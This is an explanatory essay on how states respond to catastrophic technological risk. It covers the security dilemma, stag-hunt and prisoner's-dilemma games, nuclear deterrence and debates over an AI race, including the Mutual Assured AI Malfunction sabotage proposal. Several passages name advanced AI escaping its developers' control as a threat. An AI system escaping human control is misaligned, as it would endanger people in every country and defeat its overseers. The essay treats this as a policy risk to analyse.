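# International politics under existential threats: how states respond to catastrophic technological risk

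## Existential threats and a world without a common government

A few technologies could destroy civilisation or cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons are the oldest, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the other usual candidates. Rival governments, and the firms and laboratories under their jurisdiction, develop these technologies, and no common government has the power to make them stop. Scholars of international relations have argued since 1945 about what states do in this position and what they should do.

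Nuclear weapons show the problem most clearly. The American political theorist Daniel Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes how a few great powers responded to the possibility of human extinction by building the means to cause it. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of warheads, with an explosive power equal to several tonnes of TNT for every person on Earth. Most people lived in countries that had no part in the decision. Each superpower wanted to be safe from the other, not to cause extinction, and had good reason to think that nobody else would protect it.

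### What makes a threat existential

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) defines an existential threat as one that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. He considers only threats that originate in human action, which excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. Much of the philosophical literature instead defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* repeats this definition. The two definitions mostly cover the same dangers, but they differ in some cases. A collapse from which the survivors recovered would meet only Sears's definition, while a permanent world tyranny might meet only the second, because it could destroy humanity's potential without ending civilisation. Sears's definition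 is easier to use in the study of states, because researchers can ask whether a war would bring civilisation down without first settling what humanity's potential is.

Neither definition includes probability, so a danger can be existential even if it is very unlikely. Researchers also disagree about how bad the worst case would be. Deudney thinks a large nuclear war would probably cause anything from many billions of deaths to extinction, and other researchers doubt extinction most.

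A threat to one state's survival differs from a threat to humanity's survival, because a state can end while its people live on. The Polish state ended in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided its remaining territory, but the Polish people survived. Suppose a government with nuclear weapons faces conquest by a neighbour that also has them. If it surrenders, the state ends and most of its people live. If it threatens nuclear war instead, it may keep its independence, but it endangers everyone by accepting some risk of a war that kills its own citizens and hundreds of millions of others.

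Governments have said they might take this gamble. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (Considine, 2025) reports that the United States and France say they would use nuclear weapons to defend "vital interests", a much broader category than survival, and that a 2020 Russian policy document says Russia would use them to protect its sovereignty and territorial integrity. International law does not clearly forbid such use. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not conclude whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would be legal in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

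Extinction would end every state, so even a government that cares only about its own state has a reason to prevent it. But a step that makes the state safer can make humanity less safe. Sears argues that thinking about existential threats in terms of national security could make them worse, and the government in the example shows the simplest way this could happen.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

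In international politics, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and keep most of them, but when one state breaks a treaty, the others cannot turn to a higher authority to make it comply. The United Nations does not fill this gap for existential threats. Its Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, all of which have nuclear weapons, can each veto a decision.

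Each state must therefore provide for its own security, which theorists call self-help. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist whose work shaped the field from the 1970s on, built his account of world politics on this idea. In the passages that Considine cites, Waltz treats survival as the basis of all state action, because a state can safely pursue other goals only once it has secured its survival.

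Self-help can leave states less secure, a problem John Herz (1950) described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them, so they acquire more power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to fear than it had at the start. This can happen even if no group intends to harm another. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the atomic standoff of his own day as its extreme form.

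Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the idea the form most scholars now use: many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private individuals can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies. The British saw the growing German fleet as an offensive weapon. Jervis thinks they were partly right, but that they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

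Good intentions don't solve the problem, partly because a government that is content with the status quo cannot guarantee that its successors will be, and its rivals know that.

Given all this, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that states are hard to destroy. A large country can survive being caught off guard, see what its rival does next and rearm in time, so it can trust others a little. A state that others can easily destroy has strong reasons to arm heavily, distrust everyone and perhaps strike first. Weapons that can wreck a country in an afternoon put even large countries in that position. Jervis notes that the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was about this danger. Opponents thought the country could live with a temporary Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe. He also argues that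 vulnerability can calm rivals when neither side can protect itself, because neither can then gain by attacking, and theories of deterrence start from this idea.

In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) attributes the dominance of war in international life mainly to the conflictual nature of politics, in which violence is always possible, more than to anarchy. He also holds that security competition among China, Russia and the United States has returned in force. The cause matters because measures that let states reassure one another should help if states arm out of fear, but will do much less if they arm because their aims truly conflict.

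### Why safety from extinction is undersupplied

In economics, a public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from those who did not contribute to it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Safety from extinction is about as clear an example as there is. If one country stops an epidemic that would have killed everyone, every other country survives too, even if it did nothing to help.

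Suppose a safety measure costs 200 billion dollars and is worth a trillion to the people now alive. About 4 per cent of them live in the United States, so an American government that counted only Americans would put the benefit at around 40 billion and decline. India and China each have between a sixth and a fifth of the world's population, so they would decline on the same reasoning. No single government would buy the measure, even though it is worth five times its cost. Including later generations widens the gap between what the measure is worth and what governments would pay for it. Those generations would lose the most from extinction, since they would never exist, but they neither vote nor pay taxes.

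Governments can be expected to do too little about existential threats, but not nothing, because a threat to everyone is also a threat to their own citizens. A large country that cared only about its own people would still have reason to spend heavily on protecting them. But self-interest also encourages states to develop dangerous technology, since a state that builds a weapon keeps most of the protection or prestige it brings and spreads the added danger over the whole world. For some threats, funding from willing states is not enough, because one careless laboratory could release a pathogen that all the others had locked away.

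### Two games of trust and betrayal

Theorists use two simple games to separate the reasons why states fail to cooperate. In both games, two rivals each choose whether to arm or disarm. The games differ in how each side ranks the outcomes.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both disarm | Arm while the other disarms |
| Next | Arm while the other disarms | Both disarm |
| Next | Both arm | Both arm |
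| Worst | Disarm while the other arms | Disarm while the other arms |

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he leaves only if he suspects that another will. Jervis points out that voicing this suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others grounds to suspect him. Since cooperation in this game fails only through doubt, anything that lets the parties see what the others are doing ought to help a great deal.

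The prisoner's dilemma is harder. A state does best by arming whatever its rival does, because arming gives it the upper hand if the rival disarms and keeps it from being helpless if the rival arms. So both arm, even though both would prefer mutual disarmament to that outcome. Trust does not solve this problem, because a state that was certain of its rival's good faith would still gain by cheating.

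Jervis observes that when the same rivals expect to meet repeatedly, each would willingly give up the power to cheat if the others did too, and the game comes to resemble the stag hunt. Cooperation also depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and the worst result of exploitation is the loss of sovereignty.

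Governments do reason this way, sometimes badly. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. Its author ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the case in which neither built, and concluded that Britain should build.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem, and that theorists need better models of how states could enforce agreements under anarchy. This seems a fair warning about detail, since real rivals have more than two options and may not know each other's rankings, or their own. The games still help analysts ask whether cooperation failed in a particular case because the parties doubted each other or because they were tempted to defect. Researchers have used later models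 of technology races to assign numbers to the preferences and examine whether a danger that would also kill the winner changes their order.

### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, where "state" means a condition rather than a country, from transition risks. The world faces a state risk in each unit of time it spends at a given level of technology, as Goff (2025) explains in a summary of later work on the subject. It faces a transition risk once, when it moves to a new level.

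Nuclear arsenals ready for launch are a state risk. Each year with them brings another chance of a fatal accident or a crisis that escalates out of control, so the risk accumulates. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37 per cent, and any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain eventually. The first development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is a common example of a transition risk. Much of the danger is over if the first such systems are controllable, but there may be no second attempt if they aren't.

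It makes sense to hurry under a state risk, since the aim is to get out of the dangerous condition, while a transition risk calls for preparation, even if that means delay. The distinction also affects cooperation. Rivals under a state risk face each other year after year, and such repeated interaction can sustain restraint. It can do so much less in a transition, because a government that expects the decisive step to come only once has little reason to fear later retaliation.

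Long-run survival requires the yearly risk of existential catastrophe to keep falling, fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stays finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), whose model Goff summarises, find that existential risk may peak and then decline, perhaps to zero, which would give humanity a real chance of long-run survival. This decline depends on a good choice of how much consumption to give up for safety, and in a world of separate states nobody makes that choice for humanity as a whole.

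### Repair, reform or revolution

Deudney asks which political arrangements would keep people secure and free once nuclear weapons exist. He calls this the nuclear-political question and sorts eight decades of answers into repair, reform and revolution.

Repairers think that nuclear weapons, though new in important ways, require no major change in the role of states, in war or in the world order. In their view, each state should attend to its own strategy and forces, and respond to new weapons by building better ones. They tend to see arms control as a distraction. Deudney thinks this school has in many ways had the most influence on what nuclear states do.

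Reformers rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. But many of them doubt that deterrence will stay stable on its own, because accidents happen and frightened leaders with minutes to decide may not reason well. So they add diplomacy and arms control to make it more stable. They would leave states in charge and keep a milder form of anarchy.

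Revolutionists hold that nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so deeply that survival depends on a fundamental change in the political order. Deudney calls this view nuclear one-worldism. Some revolutionists want a world government. Others fear that a world state would become an inescapable despotism, so they look for other kinds of restraint. Deudney's own proposal is of this second kind. He is therefore describing positions he opposes when he writes about repair and reform, though his descriptions are fairly scrupulous.

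Deudney's labels can mislead, because he classes deterrence as reform while many writers on deterrence call its adoption "the nuclear revolution". He does so because deterrence leaves the system of states as it was. Repairers endorse deterrence too, with larger arsenals and more plans for using them. The most important division is over whether avoiding nuclear war takes radical political change or only reform within the existing system, a question posed by Campbell Craig, another scholar of the nuclear problem. That question is just as open for engineered pathogens and for AI. A government can try to stay ahead of its rivals, agree with them on limits that both sides can check, or hand some of its authority to a common body.

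Each of these answers assumes that governments recognise a danger to humanity and then decide how to meet it, but they may not recognise it. Nathan Sears was already working on why great powers fail to deal with existential risks in the first week of his doctorate, according to *Two meetings*, an acquaintance's tribute in Global Policy. He came to look for the explanation in macrosecuritisation, the earlier step in which governments come to accept that humanity's survival is at stake, not just the nation's.

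## Security through strength and deterrence

Realism, the oldest tradition in the study of international politics, predicts that governments will treat a catastrophic technology much as they have treated other weapons, by making sure that no rival can use it against them. Realists argue that even a government that clearly sees the danger to humanity also has to worry about its rivals, and that it usually acts on its worry about rivals.

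### The realist argument

Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His theory, structural realism, explains what states do mainly by anarchy and by the distribution of power among them. It pays little attention to the character of their leaders or governments. If Waltz is right, replacing a dictatorship with a democracy would not do much to end its rivalry with another great power. The argument rests on four premises, and Mearsheimer holds all of them:

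1. States live under anarchy and must provide for their own security.
2. A state cannot be sure what its rivals intend, now or in the future.
3. The balance of power shifts, so a rival that is too weak to attack today may be strong enough later.
4. Survival comes before every other goal.

Realists conclude that a state should want to be strong compared with anyone who might attack it, and should distrust any agreement that might leave it weaker.

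Mearsheimer accepts that rivals cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because this suited them both, while they continued to compete for power. He also thinks that wars between great powers are unlikely, since modern weapons make them so destructive. But regardless of international law, he expects leaders who feel seriously threatened to consider preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from growing stronger.

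Realists also think that states care about relative gains, which are what a state gains compared with its rivals. An agreement can leave both parties better off and still fail, because the party that gains less fears what the other will do with the difference. The American realist Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains from an agreement, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state worries about the gap between the two gains. Suppose a treaty on AI is worth 10 units to the United States and 16 to China. If k is 0.5, the United States values the treaty at 7 and signs. If k is 2, it values the treaty at −2 and refuses, although the treaty would make it safer. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies.

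A shared danger increases what both sides gain from a treaty. If both governments were certain that everyone would die without it, they would hardly care which of them gained more. But they are rarely certain, and they can immediately see the advantage they would lose, while the catastrophe is only a possibility that their own experts may disagree about.

### Staying ahead

The simplest policy that follows from these premises is to stay ahead of every rival, though realists disagree about how far ahead. Waltz thought a state with too much power frightens others into joining forces against it, so a sensible state stops seeking more once it is secure. Mearsheimer sees a more relentless struggle, in which a state may seize an opportunity to gain power now because it could be less safe later.

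Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued for an American lead in AI in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, a process called an intelligence explosion. The first country to go through it could gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian government might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, so he wanted the United States to compete fiercely.

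He also claimed that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thought a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by putting extra work into alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If the United States were eighteen months ahead, it could pause for a year during the most dangerous stage and still finish first, whereas a country only one month ahead could not pause at all. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

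The best argument for racing is that the leader could use its lead to make AI safer, since this argument doesn't require ignoring the danger. But it works only if a country has a lead and chooses to use it that way. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Such a government would probably use its lead to get further ahead.

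Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking first. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Other critics, such as Gideon Futerman, object to treating a danger to humanity as a matter of national security at all.

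Even so, the idea of a race has had some influence in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

### The nuclear revolution

Deterrence is meant to keep a state secure even without a lead over its rivals. Soon after Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. Later writers developed his idea into the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack makes major war irrational and changes how great powers behave.

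Deterrence theory starts with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still devastate the attacker. States build one by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Such a force can be smaller than the enemy's. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of them. The remaining 20 could destroy 20 cities, and few goals are worth that loss to an attacker.

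When both rivals have forces that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker in retaliation, each is vulnerable to the other and neither can gain by attacking, which eases the security dilemma. Extra weapons also become less useful, since each state can already destroy its enemy.

Vulnerability should then make leaders cautious. According to an essay for E-International Relations, Waltz argued that leaders entering a nuclear war do not know whether their country will survive, whereas in a conventional war they are unsure whether they will win. Even a reckless leader can understand this without much calculation. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis therefore expected the superpowers to avoid war with each other, have few serious crises, and get little political benefit from having more warheads than the other side.

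Waltz took deterrence theory furthest, arguing in a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better" that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make the world more peaceful. His view had changed considerably since his first book in 1959, which, as E-International Relations recounts, argued that war recurs because nothing in an anarchic system prevents it. By 1981 the great powers had avoided war for more than three decades, and he had come to think that nuclear fear was the main reason. Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that handle nuclear weapons make mistakes that could lead to war.

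A threat to retaliate must also be believable, which is difficult because retaliation would not bring back cities that an enemy has already destroyed. It is even harder to believe that a state would sacrifice its own cities for an ally. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War strategy, argued that leaders can threaten to let a crisis continue, knowing that it may get out of control, rather than threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately. This probably frightens opponents, but it works only because the risk of catastrophe is real.

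### Why nuclear states kept competing

The United States and the Soviet Union went on building more accurate missiles, tracking each other's submarines, working on missile defences and competing for allies around the world even after each could devastate the other in retaliation. If the theory of the nuclear revolution were right, they should have relaxed at that point. Jervis thought that much of this competition was a mistake, and that American planners had failed to understand the weapons they controlled.

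Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the planners understood them well enough. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they argue that mutual vulnerability is hard to establish and that states can sometimes escape it. Better sensors and guidance help an attacker find and hit hidden weapons. In the example above, if the attacker destroys 99.5 per cent of the 400 warheads instead of 95 per cent, only two survive, and missile defences might stop those. A state whose second-strike force is safe today therefore has reason to worry about the next twenty years, so it keeps competing and still cares about allies, territory and military technology, much as states did before 1945.

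Lieber and Press explain the arms competition better than Jervis does, since it is hard to believe that two governments made the same expensive mistake for decades. Their argument is compatible with the claim that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because a government can fear nuclear war and still look for a way to win or at least survive one. But if Lieber and Press are right, states keep trying to escape mutual vulnerability, and any new technology that seems to offer a way out will tempt them.

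Some analysts worry that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues instead, in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If second-strike forces survive, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack and has much less to fear from a rival's lead. Otherwise, the losers of the race may be unable to rely on nuclear deterrence when they need it.

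### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang assume the more worrying case. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff between the superpowers.

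Any power that can sabotage or attack its rival's AI projects can threaten to do so. China might threaten an American project, but the United States might also threaten a Chinese one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal, asks what the United States should do if China took the lead. The targets are the projects themselves and the data centres, power supplies and chips they depend on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list the methods as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes, backed by the threat of further military escalation.

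The time for sabotage is when a rival makes a bid for dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) identifies this mainly with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own rather than assisting human researchers, as they do now. If the state running the recursion keeps control of the result, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, so even its allies would have reason to object.

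Hendrycks and Khoja think states can carry out these threats because AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could harden its projects against attack, but this would take time and money away from the race.

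MAIM should be stable because neither side gains much by defying it. A state expects that if it races, its rivals will sabotage the project or start a war, so it prefers to develop AI at a pace they will tolerate. The rivals can see that it is doing so and have no need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to support this arrangement by discussing their red lines, agreeing on the steps of escalation and opening data centres to inspection. They regard sabotage as a crude first step toward a system that verification could later make more reliable.

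It is somewhat unclear whether the paper is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads it as a forecast that great powers will stop their rivals by force. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as both, saying that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, and that MAIM would make this less chaotic.

### Thresholds, detection and the threat of war

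Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. The table lists their seven points alongside the answers in Hendrycks and Khoja's essay.

| What nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja in reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, since nobody can mistake a nuclear attack | AI advances gradually, and no single step obviously crosses a line | An intelligence recursion can serve as the line, and threats can work without a precise one |
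| Visible attacks | States may hide AI projects or misjudge what a rival's systems can do | Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspections could add to what spies learn |
| A known attacker | AI could disguise who launched an attack | The risk of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an attack by advanced AI | MAIM relies on acting first, so it does not need retaliation |
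| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | The victim could rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere | Current projects are highly vulnerable |
| Weapons that stay under control | Advanced AI might escape control | This gives rivals another reason to stop a reckless project |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Norms will change as officials see what is at stake |

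Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM works by prevention, so the survival of retaliatory forces matters less than it does for nuclear deterrence. The objections about thresholds and detection are harder to answer, because a state that plans to act before its rival succeeds must know how close its rival is.

A foreign government would find it hard to tell when an intelligence recursion had begun. AI already does much of the engineering work at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 90 per cent the next, a rival has to decide when to act, and each step looks too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence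 Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the standard conditions for deterrence. He worries that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

They also argue that deterrence can tolerate vague lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. This is a good point about ambiguity in general, but a country considering an attack on the American power grid knows that it would be attacking. A company that automates its research a little further may not know that a foreign government would treat this as a bid for dominance.

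In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on detection. A state with poor information could miss a breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but reply that it comes from the race towards superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They may well be right, but a proposal to make the race stable still has to reduce the danger, and their suggested remedy, verification, requires cooperation that rivals find difficult.

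Rivals may also not believe the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear weapons could deter the saboteur. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Security measures could make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

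Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research institute RAND observe that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 5 units, success is worth 100, and sabotage works nine times out of ten. Racing then has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5, compared with zero for not trying. If the only penalty is losing the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time before racing stops being worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to this critique that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer, because the racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That would slow the racer down, but it would also leave its rivals closer to war.

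In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examine the conditions that have pushed states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI. They consider a preventive attack over AGI much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do, and find that the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe about the power of AI. Rendall and colleagues share their doubts, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

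If preventive attack is unlikely, the race is less likely to cause a war, but MAIM is also a weak deterrent because its threat isn't credible. If leaders come to believe that superintelligence would determine who rules the world, they will take the threat seriously, but they will also be much more likely to attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this situation is coming anyway and that governments should prepare for it, which is probably the strongest argument for the proposal.

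In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce, rather than stake its safety on winning the race or restrict progress. The plan avoids several weaknesses that Rehman and co-authors, including Mueller, saw in MAIM, since a country can strengthen its defences without knowing exactly how far its rivals have got. But defences against a rival's weapons would offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

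### When survival means two things

Every policy in this section aims at the survival of the state, which realists define broadly. Mearsheimer counts a state as surviving only if it keeps its territory and population and still decides its own affairs. He prefers this definition because he thinks governments behave as if they accepted it, and they often do. But under this definition, submission to a rival and human extinction both count as failures to survive, so a government that thinks this way may risk extinction to avoid submission.

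Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. If two governments each accepted a 10 per cent chance, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would lose control would be 19 per cent. People in every other country would bear that risk too.

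Realists can argue that human extinction would end the state too, and the fear of nuclear war led some prominent realists, including Hans Morgenthau, to look favourably on a world state. But most governments will see a powerful rival as the more familiar and more probable danger. Strength is a reasonable answer to a rival, but it offers no protection against an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. The country leading the AI race may be the first to build such a system.

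MAIM partly addresses this problem by giving each state a selfish reason to stop reckless projects in other countries, but it does less about recklessness at home. A state can also protect itself by making its rival's technology safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They recommend that governments likewise share solutions to AI alignment, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

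## Cooperation between rivals without a world authority

The United States had selfish reasons for sharing knowledge of weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Institutionalist scholars think self-interest can support much more cooperation. They accept that states act in their own interest under anarchy, but think rivals will restrain themselves if each can see what the other is doing and expects to keep dealing with it.

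### Repeated dealings

The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, tested this idea with a computer tournament. He invited game theorists to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. Each player got $3 for a round in which both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got $5 and the other got nothing. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod ran a second tournament with many more entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first, and Tit for Tat won again.

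Something similar happened in the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone, against their commanders' orders, because the enemy could easily shell their rations in return. This restraint did not require the two sides to like or trust each other. Axelrod attributes it to the static front, which kept the same small units facing each other for long periods.

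The value of cooperating depends on how likely the players are to meet again and how quickly they discover cheating. Suppose two rivals play for Axelrod's stakes, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Cooperation ends for good once one discovers that the other has cheated. Steady cooperation is worth $3 ÷ 0.2 = $15 to each rival. A cheat whose rival notices after one round gets $5 and then $1 a round, worth $9 in total. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, cheating is worth about $14.80, slightly less than cooperating. If it takes four, cheating is worth about $16.80 and cooperation breaks down.

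Axelrod thinks an arms control agreement can be stable only if the parties can detect violations early. He also advises governments to respond promptly but moderately to small violations, though he began the project believing that one should be slow to anger. Critics think governments do the opposite. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

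Oye (1985) sets out several other limits of reciprocity in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Reciprocity requires states to expect to deal with each other again, which they nearly always do, except perhaps in a global nuclear war. It also requires the stakes to stay roughly the same from one round to the next, which is a much stricter condition. Decisions about military budgets meet it fairly well, but a surprise attack that could cripple the rival does not, because it would change every later round.

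Governments may also disagree about what counts as cheating, as the superpowers did over the terms of détente in the 1970s. Or they may be unable to reciprocate a rival's restraint, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon. Sometimes at least one side prefers an arms race to any mutual limit. Oye calls this Deadlock, and he advises analysts to check for it before asking why cooperation failed.

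In 1998 James Fearon argued that a long future can make agreement harder to reach. If a treaty will last for decades, its terms matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

### What institutions add

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, argued that cooperation on trade and money continued in the 1970s, even as American dominance declined, because states kept up international institutions that they found useful. Through a treaty with regular meetings and a small staff, members learn what the others are doing and share a standard for deciding whether somebody has cheated. A treaty also saves effort, since twenty states that dealt with each other only in pairs would need 190 separate agreements.

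These institutions do not need the power to punish, because members punish offenders themselves by withdrawing their own cooperation or by trusting them less on other matters. Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* argues that the success of reciprocity depends both on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which states negotiate.

Keohane took most of his evidence from economics, where a government that trusts the wrong partner loses some money and can try again, whereas the same mistake over weapons may leave it no second chance. Mearsheimer goes further and argues that institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little effect of their own. This is hard to reconcile with the effort those states put into designing them, but it is a good reason not to expect an institution to restrain a great power that has decided to break out of it.

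### When one side gains more

Realists also object that worry about relative gains can stop a treaty that would help both sides. In the example of Grieco's formula, the United States could reject a treaty worth 10 units to it because the treaty is worth 16 to China.

The parties can sometimes even out their gains. If an agreement would give China 16 units and the United States 10, a Chinese concession that moved 3 units to the United States would leave each with 13, and it would no longer matter how much Washington worried about relative gains. Negotiators use unequal limits, exemptions and payments for this purpose.

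In a deeper reply in 1991, Robert Powell argued that a state should worry about its rival's larger gain only if the rival could use it to threaten or attack. If war would be too destructive for anyone to start one, the gap matters much less. In the same year, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains also matter less as the number of states grows, since a state that falls slightly behind one partner may pull ahead of several others. Snidal's argument is weakest when two powers dominate, as the United States and China do in AI. Powell's depends on military technology, because a larger gain becomes dangerous if it helps a rival win a war.

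### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is more severe at some times than at others. The first is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

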